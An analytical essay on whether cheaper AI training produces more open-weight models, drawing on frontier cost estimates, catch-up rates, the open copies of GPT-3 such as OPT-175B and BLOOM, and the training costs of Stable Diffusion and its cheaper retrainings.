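# Does Cheaper Training Lead to More Open Language Models? Evidence from Model Releases and Creative Markets

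## Two trends in training cost, and why cheap training was expected to produce open models

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It makes these predictions using its weights, billions of numbers that start out random. Training adjusts the weights over trillions of words until the predictions are good, which takes a very long calculation on specialised chips. Developers do much of the training on general text (pre-training), then teach the model to answer questions, write code or reason before it replies (post-training). Anyone who has the finished weights can run and alter the model without paying for the training again.

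An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2 (July 2023), is one whose weights the public can download, even if the licence restricts their use or the developer withholds the data and code. An open-source model also comes with enough code and information about its training data for others to study how it was made and rebuild it. Companies, including Meta, often call a model "open source" when they have released only the weights. The difference affects cost, because rebuilding a model means paying for a training run, while downloading one costs almost nothing. Users can access a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, only through its developer's own service or partners the developer has chosen.

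The cost of training a model to any given level of ability falls fast. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For language, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) compares the roughly $43,000 that OpenAI spent on training GPT-2 in 2019 with the $73 that Andrej Karpathy needed seven years later to match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. The simple case for expecting cheap training to produce open models is that when the cost of making something drops several hundredfold, more people can make it, and some of them will probably give it away. But the cost of training the most advanced models has been rising over the same period, so which trend a developer faces depends on what it wants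 to build.

### What a frontier run costs

A frontier model is one of the most capable models publicly available at a given date. A frontier-adjacent model is about as capable as frontier models were some months to about a year earlier. Capability is hard to measure on a single scale, so cost studies tend to define the frontier by training computation. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the training cost of 41 models that ranked in the top ten by training computation when they were released.

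The study's main measure counts the value that chips, servers and cables lose during a training run, plus electricity, because the hardware can be used again afterwards. This amortised cost was about $40 million for GPT-4, released in March 2023, while buying the hardware outright cost about $800 million. A newcomer without a cluster has to find that larger sum or rent, and estimates based on cloud rental prices were on average about twice as high as the amortised ones. Across the whole development of four well-known models, staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost and energy for only 2–6%.

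Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI and employs several of those authors. Using the amortised method, it estimates that the final training run cost $2 million for GPT-3 (2020), $50 million for Llama 3.1-405B (2024) and $500 million for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. The final training run is the computation that produces the released model, so these estimates exclude earlier experiments, failed runs, staff and data.

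Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with figures for November 2026, now gives a factor of 3.5. The dashboard doesn't show how that number was derived, but it is consistent with the other figures there. Computation for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives for the largest models, while chip performance per dollar has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Five divided by 1.49 is about 3.4. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, cost grew roughly threefold a year, which is between the old estimate and the new one. Chips are getting cheaper, but the leading developers increase their purchases of computation much faster than the price falls.

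### How fast catching up gets cheaper

Matching a level of ability that someone else has already reached gets cheaper each year, partly because chips get cheaper but mostly because better algorithms and data reduce the computation required. The catch-up rate is the factor by which the required computation falls in a year. Published estimates of it vary widely, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites a range from 3 to 60.

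The low end comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a standard scaling law, which relates a model's prediction error L to its number of weights N and the amount of training text D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to data. The paper then lets the effective values of N and D grow by a fixed percentage each year, so that a model from 2022 counts as larger and trained on more data than a model from 2015 with the same N and D. The paper fits this equation to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the computation needed for a given error halved about every 8.4 months. This is a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3.

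The high estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which looks at models from 2023 to 2025. Scher uses a simpler method. For each score on an index of common AI tests, he tracks the least training computation any model has used to reach it and measures how fast that minimum falls. The median fall across scores is 16-fold per year, and a weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, is about 60-fold.

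Part of the disagreement is about what each study measured. Ho and colleagues covered only pre-training, and their data stop in 2023, before the first reasoning models. They measured how well a model predicts Wikipedia articles and a standard collection of English text. Scher used a set of tests that developers can target with their data and post-training, so a model may gain a great deal on the tests while its raw prediction of text improves only a little. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) goes further and suggests that better data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most of the measured gains. Some of that data consists of other models' outputs (the industry loosely calls training on them distillation), and the small model's training cost then excludes what the large model cost. The saving is still real for a follower, as long as a stronger model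 exists and its owner does not block the follower from using its outputs.

The statistics also differ, because a line through record-holders may rest on three or four models, and one unusual model can change its slope greatly. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and around a fifth of the training computation. Annualising that step gives a catch-up rate of 5 to the twelfth power. One of Scher's score levels produced a rate of 30,000. The older estimate is also less certain than its regular citation suggests. With updated data, its 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year, which includes nearly all the rates Scher found.

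A threefold rate is probably too low for a developer who wants to catch up today, because it leaves out post-training. A sixtyfold rate is more than a small sample can support. Epoch AI's essay estimates a rate of about 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and Scher's own forecast for the following year was 20, with a range from 2 to 200. It is better to reason with several of these rates than with only one.

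It is also doubtful that one rate holds for every budget. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) trained small models with older and newer methods and compared the computation each needed. Most of the efficiency gain came from two changes: the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer that nearly all language models now use, and a later correction to the balance between model size and training text. The gain also grew with the size of the run. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the same trends to a large run of 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but this goes five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so the figure deserves little trust. Still, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026)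 treats it as settled that algorithmic progress so far has mostly favoured large runs.

This counts against the hope that cheap training will empower small developers. The 600-fold fall in the cost of training GPT-2 hints at the same thing. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 100, spread over seven years, gives a catch-up rate of only about 1.9 times a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a rate of about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed.

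### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a frontier run costs $1 billion today. With costs growing 3.5 times a year, the frontier run of a year ago cost $286 million. Since then the computation needed for that level has fallen threefold, taking the older catch-up rate, and each unit of computation has become 1.49 times cheaper. Matching last year's frontier therefore costs

$1 billion ÷ (3.5 × 1.49 × 3) = $64 million,

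about a sixteenth of what the leader pays.

If the developer is content with the same ability, this sum falls by a factor of 4.5 each year (1.49 × 3), from $64 million to $14 million to $3 million. If it wants to stay one year behind the frontier, the sum rises, because next year's frontier run costs $3.5 billion and a sixteenth of that is $224 million. To stay that close, the developer has to raise its budget as quickly as the leaders raise theirs, even though it always pays far less than they do.

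Now hold the budget fixed. Write F for the cost of a frontier run, B for the developer's budget and T for its distance behind the frontier in years. Then F/B = 15.6^T, or

T = ln(F/B) ÷ ln 15.6.

Each year F grows 3.5 times, so the lag T grows by ln 3.5 ÷ ln 15.6, which is 0.46 years, or about 5.5 months. A laboratory that spends $64 million a year on its final run starts 12 months behind, and is 17.5 months behind after one year and 23 after two. Its models still improve, but only by about six and a half months' worth of frontier progress each year. With a catch-up rate of 16, the lag grows by 3.4 months a year.

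| Catch-up rate per year | Where it comes from | Cost of a model one year behind | Yearly slip on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach, data and model size fixed | 1/8 of a frontier run | 7.1 months |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 1/16 | 5.5 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 1/52 | 3.8 months |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 1/83 | 3.4 months |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 1/313 | 2.6 months |

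Raising the catch-up rate twentyfold, from 3 to 60, only cuts the slip by about half. The slip would disappear if frontier budgets stopped growing, but even the older growth figure of 2.4 a year leaves a slip of 4.4 months at a catch-up rate of 3. The formula can also estimate relative training cost from a known lag. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber skills. That lag implies a final training run costing a fifth to a quarter as much as the frontier's if the catch-up rate is 3, and about an eleventh as much if it is 16.

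All this generously assumes that the rates stay constant and are the same for small and large runs, though the work on scale gives reason to doubt that they are the same. It also assumes that the follower pays the same for chips as the leader, although several leading companies design their own. Finally, it assumes that the follower learns the leader's methods without delay, but Pilz and colleagues observe that OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 and disclosed almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023.

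The most important assumption is that only final runs count. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of released models' final runs with their makers' total spending on R&D compute. Final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion total in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their totals in stock-market filings, the share was 12.3% (Z.ai, $216 million) and 22.6% (MiniMax, $141 million). The rest was spent on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. At these shares, the $64 million run would imply total R&D compute spending of roughly $280 million to $670 million, excluding salaries.

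Followers might avoid some of this because they can see what worked for the leader and have fewer dead ends to explore. Their final runs should then take a larger share of their total spending. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai hardly does. MiniMax's share also depends on an uncertain estimate for one family of video models, and without that estimate it would be at least 12.2%. If followers could divide their spending as MiniMax does while the leader divides its spending as OpenAI does, staying a year behind would take about 1/37 of the leader's total rather than 1/16, but three companies are too few to tell whether they can.

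### From cheap training to free models

Cheaper training was expected to produce more open models because more organisations would be able to afford to train a model with a given ability, and some of them would be willing to publish the weights. Everyone else could then copy the weights at almost no cost.

Pilz and colleagues provide the theory for the first step in the chain, which they call the access effect. As training becomes more efficient, abilities that only the largest investors could afford come within reach of mid-sized companies, and eventually of research groups and individuals. *The Closing Window* presents the same process as a danger, because a government that monitors only large clusters will miss dangerous models once small clusters can train them. Neither work, however, argues that lower costs lead to open release. Pilz and colleagues treat release as a way around the cost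 of training. When a rich developer publishes its weights, people who could never have afforded a training run get the model anyway, and this would be just as true if training never became cheaper.

So the chain needs a separate argument for why developers who are able to publish a model would be willing to. The best argument is that few need to be willing, because weights are a file, so one release can serve every user in the world, and the developer cannot take it back. If each able developer independently has a one-in-ten chance of publishing, the chance of at least one free model is 10% with one developer, 41% with five, and 88% with twenty. On this view, cheaper training makes a free model more likely by increasing the number of able developers, even if each is no more willing to publish than before.

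Developers may also be more willing to give away a model that cost $2 million than one that cost $500 million, and a smaller sum brings in funders who do not need to earn it back. Epoch AI's cost data include Falcon-180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, trained for about $10 million and let the public download. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab trained InternLM with the company SenseTime for about $2 million. A science ministry or a well-funded university consortium could afford sums like these. Pilz and colleagues add that research collectives and individuals have wider interests than companies do, so their models might also be more varied.

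A lack of know-how need not stop other developers from catching up either, since it helps a lot to know that something can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its announcement, a small academic team came fairly close to matching it, scoring 80 on a standard measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. The team worked from a high-level description and used perhaps half the computation.

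A model that trails the leader is good enough for many purposes. If a filter already catches most harmful phrases, for example, a better model adds little. On tasks with a ceiling like this, the leader's advantage fades while the cost of training an adequate model keeps falling. People who want free models for ordinary work can therefore focus on the falling cost of reaching a fixed level of ability and ignore the rising cost of keeping up with the leader.

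The first objection is that efficiency gains also help the leading developers. Pilz and colleagues describe a performance effect alongside their access effect, in which the improvement that lets a small developer reach last year's level lets a large one reach a new level. *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a saving narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer laboratory more than the richer one. Otherwise, a tenfold difference in computation remains tenfold. Current differences are larger than tenfold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computation in 2026, roughly triple the year before. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Z.ai and MiniMax together spent less than $400 million on computation for research in the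 year of accounts that Denain and Wu examined.

This is a strong objection to the idea that cheap training will let open models catch up with closed ones. It gives little reason to doubt that there will be more open models, since a model can be free even if its abilities are two years behind the frontier. But it does weaken the motive to release such models, because closed developers can use the same savings to sell small, cheap models. The free model then has to compete with a paid one that is better and costs little.

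The cost of experiments affects how many developers can train a good model. A university that can pay for one training run may be unable to pay for the many earlier runs needed to learn how to do it well. If most of the cost of a good model comes from those experiments, a cheaper final run will allow fewer new developers to enter than its price suggests.

Training cost does not settle whether a company releases its models. Companies have changed their minds in both directions with no obvious link to the price of training. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Baidu, long committed to closed models, opened ERNIE 4.5 and cited its rival DeepSeek's example. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed. Meta has argued for openness, retreated from it and promised to return to it. These companies could afford to train and release models all along, and their reasons had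 to do with competitors and with what else they sell. If cost were the main force behind openness, we would expect many releases to come from organisations that had only just become able to afford a training run.

The last difficulty is that free copying weakens the reason to train new models. Once a good open-weight model exists at some level of ability, a second developer who spends $64 million to reach the same level adds very little, and adapting the existing model is far cheaper. The one-in-ten chances are therefore not independent, because the first release gives every other developer less reason to train. Cheap training might lead to one or two widely copied models and thousands of adaptations of them, which is a great many open models if adaptations count and hardly any if they don't. Some developers would still have reason to start from scratch, because the free model handles a language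 badly, its licence forbids the intended use, or a government does not want to depend on a foreign company's weights.

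## GPT-3 and its open copies, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and could often do a new task when given a few examples. OpenAI did not release the weights. It offered an API, a service through which other companies' software could send text to the model and get text back (InfoQ, 2022). Several groups then tried to build a comparable model and give it away, which makes GPT-3 an early test of whether cheaper training produces open models.

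The fullest study of these attempts is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote for Rethink Priorities. It covers GPT-3 and eight similar models. Cottier, who later led the study of frontier training costs, did most of the research between April and August 2022. Many of the numbers are best guesses, given with ranges that he thought were 90% likely to contain the true value.

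### Who released what

By December 2020, DeepMind had Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, and kept it closed. Over the next year and a half, companies including Google, Microsoft and Baidu also built models in GPT-3's class, which Cottier defines by a training run of at least 10^23 arithmetic operations. Cottier counted nine such models before May 2022, and none had widely available weights.

The first substantial open release was GPT-NeoX-20B, a smaller model than GPT-3, which the volunteer collective EleutherAI published under a permissive licence in February 2022. It had 20 billion weights and was the largest model of its type that anyone could download, according to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022).

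Meta followed in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3 by Cottier's count, with OPT-175B, a model of the same size. It released versions with up to 66 billion weights, but researchers had to apply for the full model, so OPT-175B was not quite open-weight (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). Rethink Priorities estimates that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get it this way.

BLOOM came from BigScience, an international collaboration that the company Hugging Face started with French researchers, and could write in 46 human languages. The model card in *Stronger Together* (2023) is dated 6 July 2022 and lists the licence as RAIL, which lets anyone download the weights but forbids certain uses.

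GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up Zhipu.AI (now Z.ai), followed in August. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) call its weights publicly accessible in *GLM-130B*, but in October Cottier found an application form for them much like Meta's. The summary of Cottier's study lists GLM-130B as free for anyone to download in one place and as requiring approval in another.

It is also debatable whether these models were as good as GPT-3. Cottier counted OPT-175B as a successful copy because it scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, just within the study's admittedly arbitrary limit. In January 2023 Cottier added a note that both OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely much worse than GPT-3 overall. GLM-130B has a better claim to being as good, because Zeng and colleagues report that it beat GPT-3 by 0.9 percentage points and BLOOM by 12.7 on MMLU, a large set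 of exam questions. But developers choose which tests to report, and Cottier suspected that the ones reported for GLM-130B were favourable to it.

Open models took 23 months to match GPT-3 on the most generous reading, or 27 months if GLM-130B counts as the first match. In mid-November 2022, 30 months after GPT-3, Cottier was still 90% confident that no clearly better model was available for immediate download.

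Many organisations could have released a model sooner. If each of the nine earlier models had a one-in-ten chance of release, all nine would stay closed 39% of the time, so the long wait is not very surprising. Who released a model is more informative than how long it took. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up that had raised about $35 million, trained a model slightly larger than GPT-3 in 2021 and sold access to it instead of releasing it. Meta, which had no such service to protect, and BigScience, which existed to publish a model, both released theirs. A company's plans for making money seem to have mattered more than whether it could afford the training.

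### What a copy cost

Rethink Priorities compares the resources behind GPT-3 and OPT-175B as follows, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computation, including trials and experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

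Based on the best guesses, the final training run became seven times cheaper in two years. The true factor could be anywhere from about 2 to 22, mainly because the cost of GPT-3 is so uncertain. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) cites an estimate of over $4.6 million from the cloud company Lambda, while Epoch AI's amortised figure is $2 million.

Energy use offers a check on training costs that does not depend on prices. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, list 1,287 megawatt-hours for GPT-3, 324 for OPT-175B and 433 for BLOOM. The fourfold fall from GPT-3 to OPT-175B makes a large fall in cost believable, but it does not establish that cost fell by a factor of seven. Meta also reported that OPT-175B had a seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint, but some of that reduction came from cleaner electricity.

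The totals for all computation are even less certain. Cottier assumed, based partly on one expert's opinion, that a project uses two to five times as much computation as its final run. BLOOM's final run caused about 37% of the project's computing emissions. If emissions are proportional to computation, the project used about 2.7 times as much computation as its final run, which gives Cottier's assumption some support.

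### Why the cost fell

Better chips account for much of the fall. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, which can do up to 125 trillion operations a second, and Meta used its successor, the A100, which can do up to 312 trillion. The two rented for similar prices in 2022. The A100 also has more than twice the memory, so a large model fits on fewer chips. Cottier thought the A100 could be up to six times as efficient overall.

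Developers had also learned to keep their chips busy. A model of this size does not fit on one chip, and chips sit idle while they wait for each other's results. BLOOM's engineers ran several copies of the model on different text, divided each copy's layers into consecutive groups held on different chips, and split the calculations within each layer across chips. Nvidia and Microsoft had published software for this, Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's training ran at 21% of its chips' maximum speed and OPT-175B's at 47%. Multiplying that 2.2-fold gain by the 2.5-fold gain in maximum speed gives 5.6, which accounts for most of the sevenfold fall. It is unclear how much of the 2.2-fold gain came from software, because the newer chips' larger memory also makes it easier to keep them busy.

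OpenAI helped others copy GPT-3 by publishing its design and training settings, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. Finding good settings takes many trial runs, and Rethink Priorities estimates that having them saved 8% of the total computation needed for a copy, with a range of 1–20%.

In March 2022, too late to help OPT-175B, DeepMind published new scaling laws, which showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion weights (N) and was trained on 300 billion tokens (D), which are words or pieces of words. Using DeepMind's constants in the equation for prediction error given earlier, GPT-3's limited size adds about 0.06 to the error and its limited text adds about 0.25, so adding text would have reduced the error far more than adding weights.

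Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, or 3.15 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3. Cottier looked for the combination of weights and tokens that would reach the same predicted error with the fewest operations. He found that about 15 billion weights and 1.17 trillion tokens would need 1.05 × 10^23, a third as many, and the smaller model would also be cheaper to run. Combined with the sevenfold fall in the price of operations, this would make a copy of GPT-3 about 21 times cheaper to train than the original. Only the threefold saving counts towards the catch-up rate, because the rest came from cheaper operations rather than fewer of them.

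### What slowed copying and what helped it

Cottier concludes that access to computation was the main obstacle to copying GPT-3. In the average project, computation cost 16 times as much as salaries (range 3 to 81) and 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. Rethink Priorities also found, with 85% confidence, that every publicly known model of GPT-3's class up to mid-2022 came from an AI company with over $10 million in capital or from a partnership that included one, and none from a university, volunteer group or state laboratory working alone.

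The next obstacle was the need for skilled staff. While training OPT-175B, Meta's team had to restart by hand at least 35 times in two months because of hardware failures. The model's error also sometimes rose sharply, and the team had to return to a saved copy and continue with smaller adjustments. Zeng and colleagues describe more than 30 failed trials before they found a stable design for GLM-130B. Skill can partly replace money, because experienced people waste fewer runs. Cottier estimates that only the top three to seven laboratories could have copied GPT-3 with $2 million for computation, but that four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have done it with $10 million.

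Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 first among the factors that sped up copying. Google already had the chips and engineers to build such a model, but apparently had not realised how useful one would be. Cottier ranks sponsored computation second. Without it, BLOOM and GLM-130B would probably not exist. The French state gave BigScience time on a public supercomputer, where BLOOM's final training run took 1.08 million chip-hours, worth an estimated $3.4 million. Zhipu.AI paid for the use of 768 chips for 60 days to train GLM-130B.

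Third, open tools built on one another. For example, EleutherAI assembled the Pile, a free collection of text, and both Meta and the Tsinghua team trained on parts of it. Cottier guesses that published code for training GPT-3 would have saved EleutherAI two months and Meta two weeks.

The evidence that falling costs lead to open models is therefore mixed. Meta could easily have paid for a $12 million run in 2020, so the price does not explain why it waited until 2022. The price probably did matter for BigScience. Its run would have cost several times as much with the chips and methods of 2020, and a volunteer project seems less likely to have received a public grant of that size.

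### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion weights

EleutherAI began in July 2020 with the aim of copying GPT-3 in full, and most of its early members were programmers and hobbyists from outside academic AI research, according to *EleutherAI* (2022), a paper on the group's history. They wanted the public to be able to use and examine such a model. VentureBeat reported that the founders hoped to deliver something similar to GPT-3 "as soon as August" 2021.

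The members, who were working in their spare time, missed that date because they could not get enough chips. The cloud company CoreWeave had agreed to provide a cluster for free, but a global chip shortage delayed it until the second half of 2021. In its own history of the period, EleutherAI describes two weeks of trial and error with the cluster's network, followed by crashes because nobody had planned enough storage for saved copies of the model.

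The run they completed used about a sixth of GPT-3's computation. They had planned to stop at 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had, but the model was still improving, so they continued to 400 billion. This happened to bring the ratio of training text to model size close to the one DeepMind recommended about two months later.

After the release, EleutherAI nearly fell apart. Connor Leahy, a co-founder, started the company Conjecture, and others left for OpenAI and Stability AI. The group admits that it is hard to keep volunteers who could earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year elsewhere with their new skills.

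Free models from other groups then weakened EleutherAI's motive to train another large one. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was tied with two others as the sixth-largest public model, and the largest was the size of GPT-3. EleutherAI had trained large models to give researchers access to them. Now that other groups were supplying them, it turned to studying how models work and trained a set of much smaller ones for that purpose.

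### Cottier's forecasts, four years on

In a Rethink Priorities report, Cottier gave a 70% chance that the three leading developers of language models, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less than in the previous three years. Within months, OpenAI did as predicted and disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Cottier was also 65% confident that Google would release fewer of its best language models, and Google has kept its Gemini models closed. Cottier did not forecast that both companies would also give away weaker models, as Google has done with Gemma since 2024 and OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025.

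Cottier also expected developers to keep releasing models in reaction to closed ones for at least five years, with a 70% chance that some developer would stay within a year of the frontier and want to give its models away. Developers stated this motive openly in 2022. Zhang and colleagues complained that restricted access hindered research on bias and toxicity, and Le Scao and colleagues complained that most researchers had no part in developing large models.

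By late 2026 the outcome largely fits Cottier's prediction. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model trails by six to seven months in cyber skills, well inside the one-year limit. Cottier suggested Meta as the likely source, but Meta's commitment has wavered and Chinese companies now make many of the leading releases. The motive has also changed. When Baidu opened its models, it cited DeepSeek, a rival that was already open, so it was not reacting to closed models in Cottier's sense.

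Cottier also roughly estimated that the threefold saving from DeepMind's scaling laws might allow 100 more organisations to train a model of GPT-3's class by August 2024, or about 20 after accounting for the shortage of skilled people. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Shanghai AI Lab were among those that did so in 2023. The forecast was right that the number of developers would grow, but two examples cannot confirm by how much.

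### GPT-3's level at today's prices

In 2022 the start-up MosaicML, which sold tools and computing power for training models, offered customers a model of GPT-3 quality for under $500,000. The price was plausible, since Cottier estimated that a final training run using DeepMind's recipe would cost about $290,000 on a developer's own chips and $960,000 on rented ones.

Today's cost has to be estimated from the best recent measurement, which is for GPT-2. Karpathy's $73 run, according to an account quoted by Willison (2026), used eight Nvidia H100 chips for about three hours, or about $3 per chip-hour. If an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, around 40% of its maximum, the 1.05 × 10^23 operations in DeepMind's recipe would take about 73,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $220,000 at that price.

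That estimate assumes no improvement in training methods since March 2022, so it is probably too high. Karpathy's figures imply that the cost of matching GPT-2 fell 2.5-fold a year. If the cost of matching GPT-3 fell equally fast from Cottier's $12 million, a final run would now cost about $30,000. The true figure is probably between these two, and a single university research group could afford it. Few groups would have reason to train such a model, since much better ones are free to download.

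## Stable Diffusion, a cheap image model given away in 2022

Open language models took about two years to match GPT-3, and even then most people had no computer that could run them. The wait for an open image model was much shorter. In April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which turns written descriptions into pictures, and offered it only as a service. On 22 August, the British start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a rival that anyone could download and run on a home graphics card. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2022) wrote that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that Stability AI had "released the whole thing".

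Stable Diffusion came closer to being open source than most models called open source, because the release included the code and the training pictures came from LAION, a public collection. Its licence, like BLOOM's, forbids certain uses, but Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* confirms that it allows commercial use.

### How it makes a picture on a home computer

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and the model has to predict that noise from the spoiled picture and its caption. Training reduces the average of

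‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²,

where ε is the noise that the software added, z_t is the picture after t steps of added noise, τ(y) is the caption turned into numbers, and ε_θ is the model's prediction. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, perhaps 50 times over, with the user's text steering each prediction.

Earlier diffusion models worked on every pixel, which was slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reported in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that training the strongest ones took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on one V100 chip. They first trained a network to compress pictures, because most of the data in a digital picture describes detail that people don't notice, and then ran the diffusion on the compressed version. In Stable Diffusion, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with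 three colour values each (786,432 numbers) becomes a grid of 64 by 64 with four values each (16,384 numbers). The diffusion model therefore handles 48 times fewer numbers, and the compression network then turns the result back into a full picture.

The model is also small. *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (2025) gives Stable Diffusion 2, which followed within months, 865 million weights, about half a percent of GPT-3's size. Rombach and colleagues explain that a diffusion model can work with so few weights because it reuses them at every step. Stability AI said the released model would need 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory.

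### What the training cost

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, wrote on Twitter that training had used 256 A100 chips for a total of about 150,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $600,000 at market prices. The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* compares this with his estimate of a million chip-hours for DALL-E 2. Both figures come from Mostaque, who had a reason to make his own model look cheap.

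CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, by the researchers who led the work, gives some further support to the figure for Stable Diffusion, since it lists the same chips and hours. Divided among 256 chips, 150,000 hours is 24 days, which fits the month of training described in Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The price is less certain. Clark's AI research newsletter, *Import AI 328*, also cites Mostaque but gives about $300,000. The two prices would be consistent if the higher one was based on $4 per chip-hour and Clark's on $2. At those rates, a million hours for DALL-E 2 would cost $2 million to $4 million, but that estimate rests on one competitor's guess. The Decoder also thought DALL-E 2 performed better at the time, so the comparison may not be between equally good models.

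According to the launch announcement, Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on a cluster of 4,000 A100s, which could have supplied a million chip-hours in under 11 days. The company could probably have trained a model as expensive as DALL-E 2 and given that away instead, so the low training cost may not explain why Stable Diffusion was free. Its modest hardware requirements may have mattered more, because few members of the public could have used a free model that needed a data centre.

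### Retraining it for less

The start-up MosaicML then tried to make the same kind of image model more cheaply. Based on measured training speed, it first estimated that training would cost $160,000 and take 256 chips 13 days, or 78,735 chip-hours. Using only eight chips would cut the cost to $99,000, because chips in a small group spend less time waiting for one another, but training would take 259 days.

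MosaicML then trained a model for $47,700. In *How We Trained Stable Diffusion for Less than $50k (Part 3)*, Patel, Yuen and colleagues judge it comparable to Stable Diffusion 2 and put the cost at an eighth of what Stability AI had reported. They used its network design and about the same number of training pictures, so the saving came from removing waste. For example, the usual software compressed each picture every time it came up in training, while MosaicML compressed them all once beforehand. MosaicML also did more of the arithmetic at lower precision, which freed enough memory to process larger batches. The team estimates that without restarts and testing, the run would need 21,000 chip-hours and cost under $42,000.

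MosaicML was advertising its own platform, but other companies trained models for similar amounts. Salesforce trained XGen-Image-1, a model of nearly the same size, for about $75,000 on Google's chips. It found that the model followed written instructions as well as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1.

The lowest figure, $1,890, comes from Sehwag, Kong and colleagues (2024) at Sony AI and the University of California, Riverside. In *Stretching Each Dollar*, they trained a model with 1.16 billion weights in 2.6 days on a single machine with eight H100 chips. Training cost in this kind of model is roughly proportional to M × N × S, where M is the number of pictures processed, N the number of weights and S the number of patches into which the software cuts each picture. They kept N large and reduced S by hiding 75% of the patches during training. Hiding that many usually ruins the results because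 most of the picture never reaches the model, so they first used a small network to mix information between patches. Each remaining patch then carries some information about the whole picture.

Sehwag and colleagues put their cost at 1/118 of Stable Diffusion's and 1/14 of the previous cheapest method's. Even spread over two years, a 118-fold fall is about elevenfold a year, much faster than the 4.5-fold fall that the older catch-up rate implies for language models. The comparison makes the new model look somewhat cheaper than it was. According to the supplement to *Stretching Each Dollar* (2025), the $1,890 leaves out the cost of compressing the pictures and encoding the captions, and the compression network came ready-made from Stable Diffusion XL, a later Stability AI model. Other image models also generated some of the 37 million training pictures. A team can train an image model this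 cheaply partly because others have already paid to train expensive ones and released them.

### One free model and its many alterations

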